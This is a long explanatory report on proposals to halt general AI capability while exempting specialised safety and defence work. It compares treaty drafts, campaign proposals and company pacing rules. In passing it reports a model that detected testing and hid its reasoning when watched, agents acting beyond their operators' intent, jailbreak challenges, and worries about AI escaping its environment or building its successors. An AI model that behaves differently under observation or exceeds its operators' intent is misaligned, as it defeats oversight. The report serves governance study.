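# Holding general AI capability while advancing specialised systems for alignment and defence

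## What a capability hold is and what makes a system narrow

A capability hold is a deliberate stop to increases in the general capability of AI systems, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. General capability is ability across many unrelated tasks, as when a single model can translate a contract, find a bug in a program and solve a geometry problem. Several proposals for a hold depend on the distinction between general capability and skill at one kind of task. They would stop general systems from improving while specialised work continued in areas that might make AI safer or the world harder to attack. An exemption is a class of AI work that a hold explicitly allows to continue.

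Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes one call for a hold, the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace after incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended. A month later more than two dozen researchers proposed stopping the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years.

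The basic case for stopping, as Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that if developers need longer to make the next generation of systems safe than the race allows, something has to slow the race. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He uses the broader term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and limit AI development when safety requires it. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which only halts further progress, from regimes that also allow alignment research during the halt and "green-lighting", the approval of further steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting alone is easier to design, but Carlsmith doubts that a worldwide halt would hold completely for long. If it does not, it becomes urgent fairly quickly to decide what safety work may continue, and exemptions are one way to do that.

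### How a general model gains ability

Developers build a present-day general model in stages, and a hold can take effect or leak at each of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and code and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next word a little better. The developer doesn't choose a particular task for the model to learn. Better prediction of a chemistry textbook, a court ruling or a Python script improves the same score, and the model's breadth comes largely from this. Pretraining a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Few companies can make or afford these chips, so outsiders can find and stop pretraining more easily than any other stage.

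It still leaks, because training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP) is an imperfect stand-in for ability. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a ceiling on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel: it works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Researchers put the same point in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

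effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a hold caps training compute but algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, then after three years a developer who obeys the cap can train a model with eight times the effective compute. Carlsmith thinks algorithmic research is significantly harder to monitor and prevent than access to chips, and he notes that better algorithms also make any chips the hold fails to cover more potent.

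In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the weights with narrower aims. People write example answers or rate the model's attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model by rewarding outcomes, and a program can often give the reward automatically, for example when code passes its tests or the final number is right. Gains in capability come increasingly from refinement after the initial training, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report published that year. A hold that banned only new pretraining runs would therefore let a developer keep improving an existing model.

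The ten-year proposal that Nautilus describes is meant to close this gap through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. The restriction should also slow RL, since RL changes weights too. But it might slow RL less than pretraining, because much of the computing in RL goes into generating attempts, which only requires running the model.

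In the last stage, developers leave the weights unchanged and surround the finished model with software, such as a search engine, a place to run code, a memory, or a loop that lets it try again after a failure. They can also let it spend more computing on each answer, a technique that the International AI Safety Report counts as post-training, according to the summary in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). Limits on training don't restrict any of this. Rodriguez regards that as a point in favour of slowing down, since people could go on using today's models as they do now and have barely begun to exploit them. But it also means that general capability can keep rising during a hold, which is hard to prevent because almost anybody with access to a model can write software around it.

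General capability is uneven. The same Report describes leading systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at counting objects, so any ceiling on general capability needs some way to average across such extremes.

### Four ways to be narrow

A narrow system's competence is limited to one domain by its training data, training objective or form of output. People also call a general model narrow when its owner permits others to use it for only one purpose. If an exemption for narrow systems does not specify which of these four meanings applies, it could cover almost any model.

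Training data can limit what a system is able to do. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot draft a letter, because its data contained no sentences. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the principle strongly: information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. He concedes that a system can infer some things it was not given, but only within limits, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics without language. The principle is most reassuring where the domain's data look nothing like ordinary text. It is less reassuring in software security, where much of the useful material is source code and English discussion of it, so a model trained on all of that has seen a fair part of what a general model is trained on.

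Whether a training objective makes a system narrow depends on what the developer rewards. Drexler compares AI systems to vehicles, noting that a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. His AI example is a translation system scored on both translation quality and running cost. It will never plan a route for a car, because that ability would add to the running cost without improving the translations. Without the cost score, training would not select against unrelated abilities, and a system that began as a general model might keep them. Drexler also acknowledges that a translator may need wide knowledge of history, psychology or engineering to translate well, so a system with a narrow objective can still have very broad knowledge.

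A different approach is to restrict a system's output. For example, a model might be allowed to emit only formal proofs, which go straight to a proof assistant (software such as Lean that checks each step), and anything but a valid proof is discarded. Its users need not trust the model, provided they have stated the theorem correctly. Other kinds of output are harder to check. A software patch is code that somebody will run, and a passing test suite gives weaker assurance than a checked proof. A short label describing what a neuron in another model responds to may be wrong. In all these cases the restriction applies only to the output, so the system could still be highly capable inside.

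The last way a system can be narrow is in its permitted use. A bank might have access to a general model on the condition that its staff use it only to look for flaws in the bank's own programs. Such a use restriction limits what people may do with the model but leaves the model itself unchanged. It is the easiest kind of narrowness to create and the quickest to undo, since the owner can lift the condition, or a user can break it, without retraining the model.

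A capability hold concerns what a system can do, which depends on its training data and objective. Its output and permitted use affect what people get from it. A general model whose output is checked by a proof checker may be quite safe to use, but training it may have been exactly what the hold was meant to stop.

### The four areas

The specialised work that proposals most often want to protect falls into formal verification, automated interpretability, cyber defence and biosecurity. The reasons differ.

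Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets a written specification. A proof covers every case the specification describes, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. This difference matters more as AI systems write more code than people can read.

Automated interpretability uses AI systems to explain what the internal parts of another AI model represent or do. Its supporters want evidence that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, because a model may behave differently when it is tested or watched. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

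Cyber defence here means finding and repairing software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in attacks, and in 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major security competition. Defenders therefore want tools at least as good.

Biosecurity covers the prevention, detection and treatment of dangerous outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. Rodriguez lists helping to design a biological weapon among the capabilities that might have to trigger a stop. Earlier detection or faster vaccines would reduce the harm from such a weapon, whichever model had helped design it.

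Another reason applies to all of them. A hold gives researchers more time, but Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to use that time well without AI help.

### Tool AI and AI services

The idea that AI could be very useful without being a free-standing general agent predates the current proposals. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected a superhuman AI to pursue a goal of its own and hoped to make that goal benign. Karnofsky put the chance that this plan would end in disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked the theory behind it.

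Karnofsky's alternative was what he called a tool, and his model for it was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his description, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. He thought most existing software already separated the calculation from the execution, so programmers could leave the execution out.

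This distinction is between advising and acting, not between narrow and general. Karnofsky's tool could be a full artificial general intelligence, and in the terms above it is narrow only by output, since everything it produces goes to a human reader. He did anticipate one part of the case for exemptions when he suggested that a powerful tool might help so much with the theory of safe AI that it would make the earlier work on that theory irrelevant.

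Commenters on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected at once. One systems administrator wrote that a script that answers a question reliably is usually soon given the power to act on its answer, with as little human input as possible. Another commenter worried that people would carry out plans too large and complicated for them to understand, in which case keeping a human in the middle would protect very little. Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which act will outperform and outsell systems which only advise, and that somebody can misuse even a safely boxed tool. Commercial AI has since moved towards systems that act, as these critics expected, and the incidents that prompted the calls for restraint in 2026 involved agents.

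Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each a bounded job done for a client. His examples of jobs that distinct systems do or readily could perform include theorem proving, translation, aircraft design and computer security. He treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. No single machine needs to have that ability, because the services can have it collectively, with some building others. He thinks a world with such services would have little reason to build a single general agent.

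Supporters of exemptions can draw a good deal from Drexler's 2019 account, above all the claim that very strong performance on a bounded task need not bring general ability with it. However, the leading systems since then have been single models that translate, write programs and do mathematics. His separate systems may remain possible, but the market did not produce them by default. Drexler also described rapid progress rather than a halt. In his account, specialised tools automate more and more of AI research, so general capability rises quickly even though no single tool is general. A regulator who exempted narrow systems one at a time could allow the same thing to happen, particularly if some of them helped to build AI.

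### A hypothetical prover

Suppose that a hold on general training is in force and a research team wants to train a theorem prover. The system would take a mathematical statement written in the formal language Lean and return a proof. The team would train it by RL, rewarding it whenever Lean accepts the proof, and would use it to verify security-critical software. Training would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

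OpenAI used roughly that much computing in 2020 to train GPT-3, a general language model. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the run in about nine days. The run is far too large for a hobbyist but far smaller than a frontier run, and it falls below some of the compute thresholds that advocates of a hold have proposed.

Whether the team may train the prover depends on the rule. A rule that exempts systems by purpose would probably allow it, because its objective, output and intended use are all narrow. A rule that counts operations would treat the training run the same as one for a general language model of equal size, so the team could go ahead only if the run fell below the threshold or the rule included an exception.

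Training a specialised theorem prover could raise general capability in two ways. The first is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training domain. For example, a model that gets better at long formal proofs might also get better at programming or planning. The second is spillover, meaning that the project's methods, tools or hardware advance general AI development, even if the prover itself can only prove theorems. For example, the team might publish a more efficient RL method that laboratories building general AI could quickly adopt.

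The two questions can have different answers, since a permitted prover might raise general capability and a forbidden one might not. Much also depends on where the team begins, which the description above leaves open. It could train a model from scratch on formal mathematics alone, or it could start from an existing general model that already reads English and writes code, and use the 3 × 10²³ FLOP on top of the computing that went into that model. If the rule counts only the new operations, both projects count as equally small.

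## Proposals to stop general training and exempt specialised systems

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed sets of rules for holding general AI capability while exempting specialised work. It is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it, and all four writers work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Karnofsky criticised MIRI in 2012, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

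They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades, that developers are not on track to solve alignment before building it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They would stop well short of superintelligence, before AI systems can automate AI research, because such systems might find better algorithms that make up for any limit on chips.

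The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body with a Director-General would set the details and oversee compliance, and either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

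### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they sort training runs into bands by the number of operations used.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only, monitoring |
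| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much to train, and by the middle of that year developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model and because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. People could keep running the older models, since anyone can download the weights of many of them and no authority could prevent their use. An authority could prevent large modifications, however, so further training has its own limit, a tenth of the ceiling.

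A developer who wanted to train in the middle band would first have to give the Technical Body all the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. The Body could also ask for copies of the model during training, test the finished model, and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behaviour.

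The draft also covers hardware, because people might otherwise train in secret. Within 120 days, governments would have to make sure that every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s was in a declared site open to inspectors. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running half the time, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A group that stayed just under the hardware limit could therefore pass the monitoring threshold undetected, but would find it impractical to break the ban. They admit that governments may struggle to find clusters this small.

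They would restrict research too, because the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen about threefold a year, which would steadily weaken a fixed ceiling. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way around it. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train
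- ways of training across scattered chips outside monitored sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which scientists could do under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Governments could check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside former AI laboratories.

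### How the draft words its exemptions

Two articles contain exemptions, and they apply different tests.

Article IV, on training, lets the Technical Body authorise "specific carveouts". Its examples are medical technology, self-driving vehicles and tests of a model's safety, and the Director-General could add anything else he or she judged safe. Such a carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs in the middle band. An official decides case by case, based on the purpose of the work.

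Article VIII, on research, exempts some work without requiring anyone to apply. It permits and encourages research on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The exemption depends on the effect of the work, so a project with an entirely narrow purpose could fail to qualify if its methods turned out to improve general models.

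Scher and colleagues do not define narrowness in either article by a system's training data, objective or output. A company that wanted to train a large general model for doctors could therefore apply for a medical carve-out, and it would be up to the Director-General to notice that the model was general. Either country could veto the decision.

The lists include drug discovery and medical technology, which cover much of biosecurity, but neither list includes formal verification, automated interpretability or cyber defence. Supporters of work in those three areas would have to persuade the Director-General that it was safe, or show that it did not advance general capability. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version from 2026, describes the training exemptions as covering "narrow safety or medical purposes", which might include the three areas. Scher and colleagues treat the text as a starting point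 for negotiation, so a final treaty could easily add these areas by name.

### The prover under the draft

Suppose first that the team trains its theorem prover from scratch on formal mathematics, using 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is thirty times the monitoring threshold and a little under a third of the ceiling, so the run falls in the middle band. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand H100s would finish it in about three and a half days, compared with nine for the slower chips in the earlier example. Either cluster is far above the limit of 16 H100s, so the team would have to use a declared site. Training on only 16 H100s would take about seven months and still wouldn't avoid inspection, because the duty to report depends on the total number of operations, however long they take.

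The team would hand over its code, its collection of theorems and proofs, and its estimate of the computing power needed for training. One inspector from each country would have to sign before training began. The inspectors would compare the team's reinforcement learning method with the whitelist. A standard method would probably be on it, though the draft leaves the list for the Technical Body to write.

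A new method that made training much cheaper would not be on the list. If it also worked for general models, developing it could count as prohibited research, and the team could not publish it. This rule is how the draft deals with spillover, and it would apply even if the prover could only prove theorems.

The same training would be illegal if the team started from a general model that predates the agreement. Every operation it added would then count as post-training, and 3 × 10²³ FLOP is three times the post-training limit. The team could cut the run to a third of its size or ask for an exemption, but the carve-out clause mentions only the 10²⁴ ceiling and the middle band, so it is unclear whether the Director-General could waive the post-training limit.

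Developers who train a prover from scratch usually have it imitate existing proofs before they reward it for finding new ones. The draft defines post-training as a training run "executed after a model's pre-training", so an inspector might apply the 10²³ limit to the reward stage as well. The commentary suggests that Scher and colleagues meant this limit for models older than the agreement. Negotiators would have to settle the point, because hardly anybody could train a prover of this size by RL if the limit covered the reward stage.

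Under this draft, then, the prover's starting point matters more than its purpose. That makes sense if the main worry is transfer.

### Other ways to draw the line

Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the open letter of March 2023, but writes in a personal capacity. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks in the real world with little human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, while AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, is strong only in intelligence. In his view, GPT-4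 was strong only in generality.

His rules become stricter the more of these properties a system has. A developer could train a system strong in one of them without any formality. The developer would have to register a system strong in two, and a government would have to approve the safety plan for a system strong in all three before training. He would ban any system above 10²⁷ FLOP of training, or 10²⁰ operations a second in use, until countries agreed to lift the cap. His ceiling on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. He wants to hold general AI at roughly human level, so general systems could keep improving until they reached it.

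Below the cap he relies heavily on liability. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careful. They could return to ordinary liability by convincing an agency or an approved auditor that a system was weak, passive, provably safe, or narrow. He defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that it was specifically designed and trained for. This proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives regulators a definition of narrowness, which the MIRI draft lacks.

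Aguirre's test would restrict the prover less. A prover trained from scratch would be strong only in intelligence, so the team could simply train it, although national authorities might require a safety case before its release. A prover built on a general model would probably still be general, so it would need registration and outside audits. Aguirre also counts computing differently. His total for a modified model includes all the computing used for the original, so the team could not reduce its total by starting from somebody else's model.

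In this test, Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. This sensibly covers software that anyone can write around a finished model. But a general model with expert-level ability may become autonomous with only a simple program that runs it in a loop, so the middle tier of general, expert but passive systems could be nearly empty.

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the London campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would use licences to limit the general intelligence of AI systems. They would also ban systems that improve other AI systems, can break out of their environment, or have abilities that developers cannot bound in advance. The limit on general intelligence would not affect most specialised systems, but the ban on AI that improves AI could cover some safety tools, such as an interpretability system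 whose findings helped developers train better models.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a global pause on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4. A model would exceed that level if it had more than 10¹² parameters (weights), took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seemed likely to surpass GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI says it isn't targeting narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The prover's run is about thirty times too small to meet the FLOP criterion. However, PauseAI would also have an international agency approve every training run above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. It does not exempt narrow systems from that check, and a serious prover could well have more than a billion parameters. In the long term, PauseAI would also consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms.

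Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took the strictest line in a March 2023 essay for TIME. He called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs and said he might exempt only systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet. He would drop that exemption at once if it complicated the ban. The exemption defines narrowness by training data, which inspectors can examine before a run begins, whereas MIRI's test of whether a system advances general capability often requires a prediction. A prover trained only on formal mathematics might be just as narrow, but it would not qualify. Yudkowsky accepted that loss because he thought an exemption that weakened the ban could do far more harm than the exempted work would do good.

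### What the exemptions are for

Scher and colleagues exempt specialised systems mainly so that people can keep the benefits of AI, and their usual example is self-driving cars. The exemption also gives governments a reason to join the agreement, since countries outside it could not normally buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues do not expect the exempted tools to make the hold unnecessary.

They are especially sceptical about defence. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be so cheap that nobody can afford to defend against them. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might for critical computer systems, attackers may have AI tools before those systems are fixed.

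Scher and colleagues' doubts about automating alignment research matter more for the design of exemptions. Some people argue that a short pause would be enough, because AI could carry out the research quickly. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked towards automating it until the company disbanded the team, and it remains a focus for Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Scher and colleagues grant that the plan might work if companies acted with far more caution than they do now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains, may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable version would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need to have already aligned these early systems, or to get useful work from misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and they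 doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of having succeeded.

Aguirre makes a similar objection with a story about a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes instructions for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders happen to care about ferns.

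These arguments concern general systems, and the best reply is that specialised tools might help without being general. A theorem prover can be far better than any human at finding proofs without having any information about the people who use it. If Lean checks its proofs, nobody has to trust the prover. Researchers would then not have to choose between a system too weak to be useful and one too dangerous to build. Aguirre accepts both the arguments and this reply. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on what to build instead, he calls for a large government programme to develop formal verification, so that developers could prove that an AI system has a working off-switch. He also calls for a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form using AI tools.

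The strength of the reply depends on how much of alignment research can be checked. A machine can verify a proof that a program meets its specification, but nobody has yet written a specification for a model with the right goals. If most of the difficulty is in working out what to prove, even an excellent theorem prover would leave the hardest part to the same few human researchers.

The draft would also let alignment researchers keep running existing general models as assistants on a large scale, without an exemption, provided that the work stayed out of the restricted areas. Scher and colleagues left the running of models mostly unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. They think governments would also have to control the use of any model that could substantially automate AI development. If the hold began after such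 models existed, alignment researchers might therefore lose their general assistants, which would make specialised tools more valuable.

The case for exempting tools that speed up safety work also depends on how long the hold is expected to last. It is much stronger for a hold of five years than for one of decades, in which human researchers may finish that work slowly without much AI help. Scher and colleagues admit that a country outside the agreement or a secret project within it could end the hold early.

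### How a hold would end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years, experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a single, globally monitored project could continue development. Member countries would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

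Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies in more detail how such restrictions could end. He assumes a cap on training compute like MIRI's, which governments could raise in steps, and asks what conditions should be met before each increase. Past treaties offer little guidance. The agreements he examined on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment mostly specify how a country can withdraw, and none sets out particular criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

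Finke wants a condition for ending the hold to track the real level of danger, leave countries some freedom, be easy to verify and have some precedent, in that order of importance. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it has little to do with safety, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race again. An absence of AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger systems would be safe, and somebody who wanted the hold to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Only progress in preparedness, by which he means both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets his highest rating for tracking danger, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

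Finke gives several examples of such progress. Governments could ask for AI systems with provable guarantees, along the lines of a programme by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, or for a capable model whose outputs researchers could fully explain through its internal parts. They could also require a system that resists determined attempts to make it produce harmful content. Experience with that kind of test is discouraging. In one case, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Finke does not recommend any of these conditions or regard any of them as sufficient alone.

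He recommends postponing the choice. The hold would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions. If the countries could not agree on them, they could extend the hold by two years or end it. He would let a country leave on four months' notice. Companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to respond if an outsider suddenly caught up. MIRI's twelve-month notice period would give the remaining members longer to ensure the departing country could not start a dangerous project, but it might discourage countries from joining.

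Finke's timetable would make the exemptions more important than they are in MIRI's draft. Provable guarantees and models that researchers can fully explain would come largely from formal verification and interpretability, two of the fields that the draft leaves to the Director-General's discretion. If the hold slowed them as much as it slowed general AI, the countries could reach the end of the fifth year with no better conditions to agree on than at the start. Aguirre would likewise allow countries to raise his cap once developers could offer something like provable safety. PauseAI would lift its pause only for systems that developers could guarantee were safe, and it accepts that the pause should never end if alignment proves unsolvable.

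## Proposals to keep general models but limit what they are used for

MIRI and PauseAI would stop general models from improving and then decide which specialised systems may continue. The companies that build the leading general models instead want to keep training stronger ones, but restrict how each is used to build the next. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a rule under which a new model could search for security flaws on its first day but could not help build its successor for two or three months.

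This is an unusual use restriction because it limits the model's owner rather than a customer. It also covers research inside the company, where outsiders see little.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise both options in an older debate over whether the law should govern AI models or their uses. They argue that rules on uses, which are meant to leave developers free to experiment, still burden them because customers who face high compliance costs adopt less AI. Rules on models go out of date because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around its models and the computing power that runs them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few large companies that build the most powerful systems, an approach American law already takes in finance and insurance. That approach suits a rule on internal research, since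 only those companies do the research it would cover.

### Anthropic's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he thinks that developers now have to slow down.

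Amodei's greatest worry about speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he describes it as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor alone, that successor would build the next, and no human would understand the process. Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

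Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period before a developer could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report. The rule would not permanently forbid anything on his spectrum, because a developer could keep using its previous model for capability research during the wait and use the new one afterwards.

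Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research. *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, reports that safety and security work can start at once (Parekh, 2026). Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require. He may lengthen the wait over time, and he argues that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

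The two versions differ in wording as well as length. Anthropic's voluntary rule covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so it depends on the purpose of the work. The legal proposal covers any use of the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", so it depends more on the effect. MIRI's draft treaty has the same split between its article on training and its article on research. The difference would matter to an Anthropic team that wanted to use a new Claude model to help train a specialised theorem prover. The voluntary rule would seem to make the team wait 14 days, since the prover is a future AI model, unless Anthropic counted the project as safety work. The legal rule might not apply, because the prover is not a frontier model.

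Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Any rule about use depends heavily on secure weights, because it binds only the people who accept it, and a thief who copied the weights could use the model to help develop its successor the same day.

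The delay also produced a clear example of the work that the exemption protects. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its own models did much of the finding. Although this is cyber defence in the narrowest sense, the models were general ones. The company moved dozens of technical staff from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

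The last part of Amodei's plan comes closer to a hold. He would have a qualified agency, such as the government testing body CAISI, set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. One reason is that the computing power needed to make a dangerous model will probably fall, as Anthropic had already argued in a June policy framework described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That framework would still use computing power to decide which companies to cover, applying to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

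Amodei has not proposed values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell whether the first threshold would stop the next model or a later one.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

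The limits would rise as developers gained confidence in their safety techniques and as human capabilities grew. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. For the first threshold they would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. After that, he writes, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

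This proposal restricts models, whereas Anthropic's waiting period restricts uses, although Amodei's thresholds are similar. Altman and Brockman want companies to share standards, but they do not give government a specific role or specify which work could continue while a developer waited at a threshold. As a precedent, they offer OpenAI's short pause in September 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which was exempt from the pause. They say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

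### Why safety work might need general models

The case for keeping general models in use starts from the shortage of time. Carlsmith treats capability restraint as one of three abilities that developers need, alongside making progress on safety and evaluating risk. He argues that the time available for safety research would still matter even if AI systems did most or all of it. On this view, automated safety work and restraint support each other, and a pause that exempts this work provides a little of both.

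If copies of a new model could do the work of 1,000 alignment researchers, they would do about 38 researcher-years of work in 14 days, or nearly 250 in 90 days, before doing anything to improve the model's successor. The real gain would be smaller, because many experiments can't start until computing power is available or earlier experiments finish. The head start would also soon look small if the company moved nearly all the copies to capability research on the fifteenth day.

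Alignment researchers read papers, design experiments, write and debug code, and argue about what the results mean. A general model can help with nearly all of this work, while a theorem prover or a tool that labels neurons can help with only part of it. *The Checklist*, a planning essay from inside Anthropic, claims that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. It lists a failed pretraining run and a missed advance in methods among the ways the company could lose that access.

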